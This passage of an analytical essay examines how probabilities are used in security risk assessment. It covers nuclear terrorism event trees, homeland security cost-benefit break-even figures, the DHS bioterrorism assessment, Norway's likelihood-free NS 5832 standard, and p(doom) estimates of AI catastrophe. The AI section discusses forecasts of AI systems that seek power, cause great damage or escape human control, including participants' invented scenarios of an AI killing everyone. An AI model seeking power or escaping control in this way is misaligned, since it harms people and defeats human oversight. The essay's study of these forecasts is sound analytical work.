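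With no past attacks to count, analysts rely on somewhat similar events. Bunn put the chance that a terrorist group would try to buy nuclear material on the black market at about 30 percent a year, and the chance that an attempt would succeed at 20 percent. Bunn based these figures on two groups, al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had both tried and failed. Downes and Hobbs call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning a danger people know too little about to give a meaningful probability. Their standard example is an invasion by hostile aliens, but that comparison goes too far, since real groups have tried to get nuclear material and thieves have stolen some.

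The usual method of calculation also produces extreme disagreement. In an event tree, the analyst divides a plot into steps, estimates the chance of success at each step if the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiplies those chances together. If a plot has 20 steps and the terrorists have a one in three chance at each, their chance of completing it is about 1 in 3.5 billion, close to Mueller's figure. At one in two it is about 1 in a million, and at nine in ten about 1 in 8. Experts who differ moderately about each step can therefore reach final estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds of millions.

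Downes and Hobbs have two further objections to event trees. Engineers use them to study nuclear reactors, whose parts fail at fairly stable rates, but terrorists change their plans in response to defences. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, and terrorist groups turned to hostage-taking and assassination. The method is also circular, because to estimate how likely a group is to use the black market, an analyst has to understand the group's whole strategy, which the model was supposed to help with. Downes and Hobbs would keep using the models to help groups of experts find out where they disagree, but would stop treating the results as forecasts.

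The years since these estimates appeared provide a weak test of them. If Bunn's 2006 estimate was right and the risk stayed constant, there was about an even chance of twenty years without an attack, so the absence of one is hardly evidence against his estimate. If the annual probability were one in two, the chance of twenty years without an attack would be about one in a million. The record therefore rules out only the most alarming reading of Allison, and even that conclusion assumes the risk stayed constant while governments spent billions of dollars on nuclear security.

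According to Downes and Hobbs, such numbers appear in public debate, academic work and government testimony, and analysts on both sides have used them to support their positions. They conclude that the numbers influence decisions at the highest level, but they do not identify a decision that a different number would have changed. For many decisions, a wide range of numbers would lead to the same answer. Suppose a programme to lock up nuclear material costs $2 billion a year and halves the risk of an attack that would do $5 trillion of damage. The programme is worth the money if the annual probability of an attack without it is above 0.08 percent, or 1 in 1,250. Bunn's and Allison's estimates are well above that threshold, and Mueller's is below it.

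A witness who cited Bunn's estimate of 29 percent a decade to support such a programme would have reached the same conclusion at 5 percent. The argument would still depend on probability, not just possibility, because a low enough estimate would defeat it. As with the museum bag, experts need only judge whether the risk is above or below the threshold, here roughly one in a thousand a year. Bunn also concluded from his model that plots are best stopped by securing nuclear material, and that advice could be right even if his overall probability is badly wrong.

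### How many attacks would justify the spending

By 2009 American federal, state and local governments were spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security, including domestic intelligence, than before the 2001 attacks. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) asked how frequent attacks would have to be to justify this extra spending, so they did not have to estimate the probability of an attack. They defined the benefit as *p* × *L* × *r*, the same product as in the test above.

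They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public removed 50 percent of the risk, and that the new spending removed a further 45 percent. They considered this generous to the government. The break-even rate, at which the benefit equals the cost, is $75 billion divided by 45 percent of the loss per attack.

| Loss per attack | Example | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | The 2010 Times Square car bomb, had it worked | 1,667 a year |
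| $5 billion | The 2005 London bombings, at most | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | The attacks of 11 September 2001 | About 1 a year |
| $5 trillion | A nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal, New York | 1 in 30 years |

The figure of 1,667 is the number of attacks that would succeed with no protection at all. Older measures would stop half of them. The new spending would have to stop 750, which is still about two a day and, at $100 million each, comes to $75 billion.

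If the annual chance of the $5 trillion attack is one percent, the benefit of the spending falls $53 billion short of its cost. If officials follow Cheney's rule and treat that one percent as a certainty, the same spending appears to produce a net gain of $2,175 billion.

The 1,667 figure gets the most attention, but it is a poor guide to total damage, most of which may come from a few enormous attacks. The conclusion holds even if an attack like September 2001 happens every ten years, because the extra spending would still lose $66 billion a year. It is weaker for nuclear attacks. One attack in 30 years is a chance of about 3.3 percent a year, almost exactly Bunn's estimate, though his covers the whole world. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who fears a nuclear attack should spend the money on preventing one. This is a good point, because guards and airport scanners are unlikely to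 remove 45 percent of the risk of a smuggled nuclear bomb.

Defenders of the spending can say that attacks are rare because it works. Mueller and Stewart answer that the underlying risk would approach the level regulators usually call unacceptable only if the spending were preventing more than 3,000 American deaths a year. *Hardly Existential*, their earlier paper (Mueller and Stewart 2010), argued that the actual risk was low enough to count as acceptable. They add that the plots uncovered in the United States since 2001 would have killed far fewer people even if all had succeeded. This doesn't settle the matter, because the spending may also have deterred people from starting plots. A more telling comparison is with Britain, which seemed to face a greater threat at home but spent proportionately less than half as much. If American spending were preventing thousands of deaths a year, one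 would expect many more deaths in Britain than there were.

A terrorist attack also frightens people who were nowhere near it, and they may stop flying or going out. Mueller and Stewart accept that these harms are real, but argue that officials add to them by issuing alarming warnings without saying how likely an attack is. They also cite an estimate that delays from airport security cause 500 or more extra road deaths a year by leading people to drive instead. They hope that honest information would calm the public, but this has less support. Gregory Treverton, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, used to tell audiences that their chance of dying in a terrorist attack was essentially zero, and found that the answer hardly satisfied them.

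The hardest objection is that terrorists learn, so their past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones. Mueller and Stewart respond that terrorism outside war zones has not become more destructive, and that people who expect a sudden change should explain why. Adaptation also weakens the case for guarding particular targets, because attackers can move to others, as the hijackers did. But it counts against Mueller and Stewart too, since terrorists would notice if the guards were removed. Readers with different views of terrorists can still use the break-even figure by comparing it with the number of attacks they expect.

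Private insurers priced the risk of terrorism. Mueller and Stewart report that in 2009 the median annual premium for a property worth $303 million was $9,541, which implies a chance of destruction below 1 in 30,000. They found no probability of attack in the Department of Homeland Security's published documents, only words such as "high" and "imminent", and they ask why the department could not produce an estimate if insurers could. However, the premium probably understates the risk. Aradau and van Munster note that insurers kept covering terrorism after 2001 with the help of a 2002 federal law under which the government shared the losses.

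### Whether numbers make officials bolder

Officials stated probabilities before the 2011 raid in Pakistan that killed Osama bin Laden. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) reports that the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the suspected compound at 60 percent, while other analysts said 40 percent. President Obama, who ordered the raid, later called it "a 55-45 situation", and it is hard to imagine him ordering it at one percent.

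Many intelligence officers dislike numerical probabilities because they worry that a number makes a guess look scientific, so that leaders take risks they would otherwise avoid. Friedman and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 407 national security officials on two advanced military courses, most of them American officers at about the rank of colonel, and with members of the public recruited online.

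The researchers wrote fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. They randomly assigned participants to read the probabilities in words or in numbers. In the hostage case, for example, one group read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site, and the other read that there was a 65 percent chance. There were also more optimistic and more pessimistic versions, at 80 and 50 percent. Participants rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

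| Participants | Proposals | Change in support when probabilities were numbers | Chance of so large a gap if the format made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 officials, National War College | All | −0.10 points | 49% |
| Some of the same officials | Hostage rescue, 65% version | −0.92 | 3% |
| 199 officials, Air University | Hostage rescue, 65% version | −0.81 | Under 0.1% |
| 1,458 members of the public | All | −0.45 | Under 0.1% |

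Friedman and colleagues conclude that numbers make people more cautious. This is well supported for the public but less so for officials, though no group became bolder overall. In the main sample of officials, only one of the nine versions produced a clear difference, the hostage rescue at 65 percent. The Air University sample reacted the same way to that proposal, and those given numbers also favored waiting more, by almost a full point. This may be because readers take "likely" to mean something like 80 percent. Replacing it with 65 percent would then make them more cautious because the stated odds are worse, not because they are stated as a number.

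The hostage proposal used probabilities between 50 and 80 percent, so the experiment can't show how officials would react to a one percent chance of a nuclear attack. The answers also had no consequences for anyone's life or career.

In a second experiment, participants estimated probabilities themselves, on questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. People who answered in percentages expressed more unjustified certainty than people who chose from a list of phrases, which partly supports the critics of numbers. The effect was strongest among the least accurate participants.

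Friedman has since collected 63,130 such judgements from 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries. When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only 57 percent of the time. About two thirds of them scored worse than they would have by answering "50 percent" to everything. In this larger study, switching between words and numbers made no meaningful difference. Spending about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence made officials' answers less extreme and more accurate.

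These were quick answers to a survey, and careful analysis can produce different results. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the forecasts were too cautious. But leaders in a crisis often have to rely on quick judgement, as Cheney's reported response to the briefing illustrates.

When officials gave a statement a 10 percent chance of being true, it was true 32 percent of the time, so they had underrated things they thought unlikely. This is not good evidence for Cheney's doctrine, because not every small probability should be adjusted upwards. Many of the survey's statements were true, whereas no suspected nuclear plot has yet led to an explosion, and a miscalibrated estimate of something that rare is more likely to be too high than too low. Friedman also found that officials were especially prone to believe false statements. If they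 did the same with intelligence reports, a one percent rule would have them respond at full strength to many threats that did not exist.

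## Two official methods, one with likelihood and one without

After 2001 the United States and Norway each produced an official method for assessing the risk of deliberate attacks. Both methods had to account for attackers who study the defences and change their plans. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked experts for thousands of probabilities and multiplied them. Norway's standards body published a standard that deliberately leaves out likelihood. The American method is hard to reconcile with Furedi's claim that Western governments made one general shift away from probability.

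### How the American event tree worked

President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of biological threats in a 2004 directive, and DHS completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents, such as anthrax, by the number of deaths analysts expected from terrorists using them. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of an outside review, describes the assessment's event tree, which was like the ones analysts built for nuclear plots but had several possible outcomes at each step. Its 17 stages included choosing a target, producing the agent and opportunities for the authorities to intervene. One agent's tree had 1,184 complete paths, and the largest tree had 192,928.

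A small invented tree shows the calculation. Terrorists choose agent A, which is easy to make, or agent B, which is harder to make but deadlier. They then have to produce it and avoid interception.

| Agent | Chance they choose it | Chance they produce it | Chance they avoid interception | Chance of the whole path | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% | 400 | 10 |
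| B | 90% | 10% | 50% | 4.5% | 4,000 | 180 |

The total is 190 expected deaths per attempt, and B accounts for about 95 percent of them. DHS reported only shares like these, scaled to add up to 1 across the 28 agents, and did not disclose the total. If every attempt were a thousand times less likely to succeed, B would still account for about 95 percent of the risk, but the expected deaths would fall from 190 to about 0.2.

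An official could use these shares to divide a fixed budget between agents, but not to decide how large the budget should be. The reviewers guessed that DHS meant well and wanted to soften alarming figures. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, complained that the department's approach didn't show how worried to be about bioterrorism compared with other threats. So although the method used many probabilities, an official could not use it to answer the first of the four questions, whether a different estimate of the overall danger would have changed the decision.

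### Why an attacker's choice is not a chance event

The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a review DHS itself had commissioned, found mathematical mistakes, unnecessary complexity and models more detailed than the data could support. Its central objection was to the column in the table that gives the chance of terrorists choosing each agent. Attackers adapt to defences, so terrorists who learn of a vaccine against one agent may switch to another. The council concluded that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". Downes and Hobbs later made the same point about attackers adapting in nuclear terrorism.

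Suppose the government faces the same two invented agents and can afford either a vaccine that prevents 90 percent of deaths from B or faster detection that prevents 60 percent of deaths from each agent. The attackers can see which one it buys.

| Defence | Expected deaths if attackers use A | Expected deaths if attackers use B | Total if 90% still choose B | Total if they switch to the deadlier option |
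|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 190 | 200 |
| Vaccine against B | 100 | 20 | 28 | 100 |
| Faster detection | 40 | 80 | 76 | 80 |

With fixed probabilities, the vaccine looks much better than detection, leaving 28 expected deaths rather than 76. If the attackers respond to what they see, detection is the better purchase, leaving 80 expected deaths rather than 100. The fixed tree fails when officials use it to choose a defence, because their choice changes the probabilities.

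This objection still allows some probabilities about what people will do. A goalkeeper can reasonably think that a penalty taker has a 60 percent chance of shooting left, even though the shot is a deliberate choice. The keeper would be wrong to always dive left and expect the 60 percent to stay the same. The review itself held that probability theory was suited to the task and that no alternative was needed. In an appendix, *On the Quantification of Uncertainty and Enhancing Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, the statistician Nozer Singpurwalla (2008) considered possibility theory, a mathematical system for reasoning with vague categories, and objected that it provides no way to calculate a risk.

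The committee also thought DHS had asked its experts for too much. For each outcome, DHS required a distribution showing how likely various probabilities were, instead of a single probability. The committee showed that if an expert thought a chance was equally likely to be 10 or 30 percent, the analysis would come out the same if the expert just said 20 percent. But readers can't tell from a single figure how unsure the expert was.

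### The proposed remedies

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* recommends several ways to represent an intelligent attacker. The cheapest is red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to beat the defence. This can reveal weaknesses officials have overlooked, but it doesn't show how to divide money between defences.

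Another remedy keeps most of the tree but turns the attacker's choices into decisions. At each of these points the model selects whichever option causes the greatest expected damage, as in the last column of the table. A more ambitious model adds the defender's decisions before and after the attack:

Best defence = the *d* that minimises, over all affordable defences, the largest value over all attacks *a* of [damage(*d*, *a*) − mitigation(*d*, *a*)]

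Here damage is the expected harm from attack *a* once defence *d* is in place, and mitigation is the most harm the defender can then prevent with resources already bought. A vaccine, for example, can reduce deaths after an attack only if somebody stocked it beforehand. The review also suggested game theory, which can account for uncertainty about how much harm each combination of attack and defence would do.

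The reviewers accepted that planning against the most damaging attack is very conservative, and considered this good management. This approach still differs from Cheney's one percent rule, because the attacker in these models weighs the chances of success. If the chance of producing agent B fell from 10 percent to 1 percent, its expected deaths would drop from 200 to 20, and the attacker would choose A. A planner who considered only what is possible would still prepare for B's 4,000 deaths.

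However, the committee would have removed the stage that estimates how often terrorists attempt an attack, which it called "a distracting embellishment". The results would show how much harm to expect from an attempt, but not how often to expect one. Officials would still need a frequency estimate, or a break-even calculation like Mueller and Stewart's, to decide whether a defence was worth its price. This is in tension with the committee's complaint that DHS had hidden the size of the risk.

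### What the department said in its defence

In reply to a draft, DHS (2008) said that its experts had already taken the attackers' intelligence into account. Intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decision-making before estimating the probabilities. At a meeting in February 2007, Stephen Pollock, a member of the review committee, had agreed that analysts could do this.

That answers the charge that DHS treated terrorists as mindless, but it doesn't solve the problem with the vaccine. The 90 percent in the example could come from an analyst who knows exactly why terrorists prefer B today, and it would still be wrong after the government announced the vaccine, unless somebody asked the analyst again. The experts could avoid the problem by re-estimating the tree for each proposed defence, but that would mean collecting thousands of probabilities every time.

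DHS made a stronger case against the committee's models. The models assume that terrorists know which choices will cause the most harm, but DHS pointed out that the US government could not always predict this, even after years of modelling. Real attackers act on what they believe will happen, and they may have aims other than killing as many people as possible. The reviewers had cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence that the group wanted to maximise damage, but a group can want this without knowing how to do it. In DHS's view, using the proposed models amounted to planning for the worst case.

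We can choose between the vaccine and detection without adopting either side's assumption. Let *q* be the probability that attackers use A once they know about the vaccine. Expected deaths with the vaccine are 100*q* + 20(1 − *q*), or 20 + 80*q*. If detection doesn't affect which agent they choose, it leaves 76 expected deaths, so the vaccine is better when *q* is below 70 percent.

DHS also disputed the errors, saying that only one was real and that it did not affect the results. A second, simpler analysis that scored the agents on several criteria had agreed with 75 to 80 percent of the tree's priorities. Their agreement is limited support, since both methods could share the same mistaken assumptions about attackers. In a letter that DHS (2008) attached to its reply, the risk analysts Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt challenged the committee's key recommendation after polling other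 experts. The department took their findings to mean that its approach was reasonable, or at worst open to scientific debate.

The committee nevertheless unanimously advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults. DHS said publicly that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions, so it could decide which ones qualified.

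### Norway takes likelihood out

Standard Norge's *NS 5814:2008*, a general Norwegian standard for risk assessment, defines risk as a combination of the likelihood and consequences of an unwanted event. In 2010, Norway's national security authority, police security service and police directorate published a guide to protection against terrorism that described risk through three factors: asset, threat and vulnerability. A working group turned this approach into a series of standards, including NS 5832 in 2014. NS 5832 defines security risk as the relationship between the threat to an asset and the asset's vulnerability to that threat. An asset may be a building, a group of people or anything else an organisation values. The definition deliberately leaves out the likelihood of an attack.

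The omission started a public argument in the business newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv*, where security professionals debated in November and December 2014 whether probability has any place in security and whether one method can cover both accidents and attacks. The argument is harder to settle in Norwegian, which uses one word, *sannsynlighet*, for both a calculated probability and a rough judgement of likelihood. Someone who objects to false precision can therefore seem to object to any judgement of how likely an attack is.

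The Norwegian Defence Estates Agency, which assesses military and other important buildings, was using both methods and asked the defence research institute FFI to compare them. Busmundrud, Maal and colleagues (2015), in *Tilnærminger til risikovurderinger for tilsiktede uønskede handlinger*, studied standards and guidance from several countries, visited Britain's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and interviewed nine people from different sides of the debate. They found the agency's two methods much alike in practice. In its version of NS 5814, analysts judged whether anyone had the intention and capacity to attack and whether the attack would succeed, rather than relying on how often attacks had happened. The main difference from the other method was that analysts using NS 5814 made this judgement as a separate step.

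Busmundrud and colleagues concluded that NS 5814 had the broader scientific basis, and that a judgement of likelihood was "necessary and inevitable" even for analysts who choose NS 5832. They found no agreed best practice in Norway or abroad, and they criticised how both methods present their results. A matrix of likelihood against consequences is easy to read but can look more accurate than the evidence justifies, while a drawing of three linked circles shows only which factors the analyst considered. Neither shows how uncertain the assessment is.

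### How likelihood comes back as threat

Breaking down the probability of a successful attack shows why FFI thought the judgement unavoidable:

Probability of a successful attack = probability of an attempt × probability of success if someone attempts it

An analyst who rates a threat by an attacker's intention and capacity is judging much of the first term. Vulnerability covers much of the second. Suppose two government offices have the same number of staff and the same weak gate, but extremists have threatened only one of them. Since their assets and vulnerabilities are equal, the analyst can report a higher security risk at the threatened office only by rating the threat there higher. The obvious reason to do so is that an attack there is more likely.

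The analyst could avoid this by rating the two offices the same. That would keep likelihood out of the assessment, as the standard does, but it would not help a minister who can afford only one new gate. Choosing which attacks to assess also involves likelihood, since nobody examines how a ministry would withstand every weapon that exists. So analysts who use the standard to set priorities still judge likelihood without saying so. Some Norwegian professionals accept this openly and would estimate the probability but leave it out of the final assessment. Without it, a minister who reads "high threat" can't tell whether the analyst means one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, and nobody can later check whether such ratings were right.

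Defenders of leaving out likelihood argue that the probability of an attack is often difficult or impossible to estimate. They also worry about what officials do with a low estimate, much as Clarke did about flood defences. In one of their examples, the government had decided on physical security measures years earlier but had not put them in place. This example does not fit the argument against using probability well, because the officials had already agreed to act and the failure was in carrying out the decision.

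Critics reply that without probability, an assessment can make every terrible scenario look urgent, because an unlikely attack no longer counts as a smaller risk than a likely one with the same consequences. As risk analysts, security professionals have to rank threats and say which ones an organisation can tolerate, but they also have to protect people, and few of them want to sign a document that accepts a possible attack. Where an organisation will tolerate almost no incidents, a low probability hardly affects what it does, and leaving probability out may be more honest about how it decides. But the omission also hides a choice between threats, because money spent on preventing one unlikely attack can't be spent on preventing others.

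Standard Norge has since withdrawn the 2008 edition of NS 5814 and replaced it with one from 2021, corrected in 2023. Standard Norge (2024) has also published another standard in the security series, NS 5835, which covers subjects including confidentiality and purchasing. It is less clear whether NS 5832 has changed since 2014.

### Eight governments and no common direction

Other governments fell between the American and Norwegian methods. In May 2008 DHS invited 29 specialists from eight countries, not including Norway, to compare their assessments of bioterrorism. Sandia National Laboratories (2008), the American research centre that ran the meeting, reported that most participants found consequences easier to assess than likelihood and were uncomfortable putting numbers on likelihood. Only a few countries used probabilistic methods like the American one. Some countries considered only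 the worst case, others the worst plausible case, and others a full range of scenarios.

Most still included likelihood in some form. Several defined risk as likelihood multiplied by consequences. Others multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequences, which resemble the Norwegian factors. Many used scores, for example from 1 to 5. Australia's representative called threat "a black box" because the intelligence services supplied the rating, but Australia was moving towards risk assessment. In November 2007 a government committee had agreed to rank chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers by relative risk, which Sandia's summary describes as the first risk-based approach to the country's national security policy. The Canadian delegation, which relied on about 70 experts to rate scenarios, became interested in probabilistic methods after hearing the American presentation.

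This evidence counts against a single shift from probability to possibility. Officials in the same field and year used different methods, and some wanted to use probability more. The evidence doesn't refute Furedi's broader claim about how leaders think, because a government can commission a probabilistic assessment and then ignore it. The participants reported that some decision-makers were more willing than others to use the results.

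### What security professionals rely on

Both methods depend on the people who supply the judgements. In *Sources of security risk information* (2025), de Wit, Pieters and van Gelder asked security professionals where they get their information. They drew up a list of 17 sources with eight senior practitioners. A panel of 18 others, with an average of 28 years' experience, judged how reliable and credible each source was and whether it shared their aims. Then 174 professionals in physical and computer security rated how important each source was in their own assessments.

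| Source | Panel's ranking for quality | Survey's ranking for use | Respondents who called it "very important" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| Personal experience | 2 | 2 | 62% |
| Scientific publications | 3 | 9 | 49% |
| Government intelligence | 5 | 7 | 50% |
| Gut feeling | 13 | 12 | 30% |

Personal experience ranked second for quality partly because one criterion, oddly, was whether a source shares the assessor's aims. One's own experience almost inevitably does, and the panel ranked it first on that criterion but only ninth for reliability. Another 56 percent of respondents called gut feeling moderately important, so most gave it some weight. Their gut feeling resembles the intuition that Amoore found among the designers of border software, but the professionals apply it to the conventional task of assessing risk, which de Wit and colleagues describe as having two broadly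 accepted components, likelihood and impact.

In an earlier study by the same researchers, security professionals felt they had detailed information in only about half of their assessments, yet believed they could almost always reach a decision. The new survey suggests that those with longer careers rely more on personal experience and gut feeling, and less on government information, commercial intelligence and the media. This result is fragile because the researchers reported only five statistically significant associations. If they tested all 17 sources against all five personal characteristics they recorded, about four would look significant by chance. The five form a coherent pattern, which counts somewhat in their favour.

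People learn best from experience when they soon find out whether they were right, and those who guard against rare attacks seldom get that feedback. The survey recorded what professionals say they use but did not compare their assessments with later events, so it can't show whether the veterans' confidence in their own judgement is justified.

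## Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

Security professionals who guard against rare attacks seldom find out whether their estimates were right. People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have even less to learn from, since none has happened, but many still state their p(doom), the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures that range from zero, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100 percent, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, with Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50 percent.

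### Personal statements and surveys

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that "AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. The percentage turned a claim about possibility into one about probability. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called such a number "a hunch with a percent sign" because nobody had measured or calculated anything and only the speaker's reputation supported it.

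These numbers are also easy to misread. Shendruk took Hubinger's decade to end in 2030, though it runs to 2036. She also listed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10 to 25 percent in a table of extinction estimates. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as giving that range for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", whether through a fault in the AI or through what people, organisations and states do. That includes many disasters that humanity would survive. In September 2026, Christiano gave no number but said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

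Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In one version, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median estimate was 5 percent, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2 percent.

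Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the way the survey frames its extinction question. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, says in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Who answers can matter more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a mean of 50.5 percent when asked nearly the same question before the event. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger and answered more than two years after the researchers, so the gap doesn't show that either group is wrong.

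Some of the disagreement may come from what people have read. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. People who already fear AI are more likely to seek out those ideas, so more reading wouldn't necessarily improve a sceptic's estimate. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, and attributed about 3 percentage points of that to AI.

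### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful estimates by running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate predictions in tournaments, and 89 experts, some of them on AI. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants went through four stages in which they debated in teams, revised their estimates and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for good reasons.

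Forecasters cannot be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and scored well if they came close. The table gives the median estimates.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
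| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Estimates varied even more within each group. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less, and the lowest quarter gave estimates so close to zero that they look like zero on the institute's chart.

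*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in four months of debate neither side materially changed the other's views, though both had incentives to share their best arguments. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction by 2100, with medians of 0.088 percent among superforecasters and 0.24 percent among AI experts. This is weak evidence that better forecasters worry less, because there were only five such AI experts, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, which is easier in a small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years.

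Before the tournament began, some of its organisers wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find nearer events that could stand in for the distant ones.

### Carlsmith's multiplication

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of AI catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, as analysts did for nuclear terrorism. The table compares his figures, as given in Hadshar's summary, with those of two invented readers.

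| Step, if the earlier ones happen | Carlsmith | Sceptic | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an acceptable cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 40% | 90% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| Versions that don't seek power are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive | 40% | 15% | 75% |
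| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 40% | 85% |
| *Chance of getting this far* | *13.5%* | *1.4%* | *54.5%* |
| The damage grows into an existential catastrophe | about 37% | 15% | 70% |
| *Total* | *5%* | *0.2%* | *38%* |

Carlsmith divided the last stage further, and his total of 5 percent implies 37 percent for that stage as a whole. Neither invented reader differs from him by more than 35 percentage points on any line, but as with the nuclear plots, the totals are far apart, with the pessimist's more than 170 times the sceptic's.

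Such a calculation is only as reliable as the judgements that go into it, but breaking it into steps makes it easier to see which evidence would matter. Someone who is now sure that people will build such systems by 2070 can replace Carlsmith's 65 percent with 100. If the other estimates stay the same, the total rises only from 5 to about 7.7 percent. But those estimates may change too, since faster progress leaves less time to make the systems safe.

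Hadshar's summary sets Carlsmith's running total of 14 percent after four steps beside forecasts of the probability that more than a tenth of humanity will die. The two aren't directly comparable, because Carlsmith's fourth step requires something like a trillion dollars of damage, which a large financial crisis can cause without killing anyone.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

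Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on any of these estimates. They don't object to the estimates as an academic exercise or as a guide for companies, but a government has to justify its use of power to the people it restricts. If it stops a company from openly releasing an AI model because of a forecast, someone must be able to explain that forecast.

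Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster could estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. One way is to use a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from past accidents among similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for drivers the estimate might vary by only 20 percent depending on the choice. For AI catastrophe, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, the source of most of the uncertainty.

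A good theory can sometimes replace past cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid strike that threatened humanity, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls as size increases. Physics then gives the size that would throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI catastrophe. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need, but these comparisons rest on doubtful assumptions and don't address loss of control.

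The remaining basis for a probability of AI catastrophe is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that tournament participants had written down, and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer. One forecaster imagined an AI that cooled the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and killed everyone by accident. Another imagined an AI that left for space, where there are more resources. A good record of predicting elections can be a reason to trust a forecaster's next election prediction, but it would not make anyone believe the same person's prediction that aliens will land within a year.

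### A hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue mathematically that no one can tell from a forecaster's track record whether the forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict separate sets of events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1 percent chance.

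Two common rules for scoring them are the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Let ε be G's minimum, 0.01. The two forecasters behave differently only for the 1 percent of events whose true probability is below ε, and even there the difference is small. Averaged over all events, F's advantage per forecast is:

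- Logarithmic score: about ε²/4 = 0.000025
- Brier score: about ε³/3 = 0.00000033

Luck easily hides advantages of this size. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores will typically be off by √(0.1/*N*). For F's advantage to show, that error has to shrink at least to the size of the advantage, which means:

*N* ≥ 0.1 / advantage²

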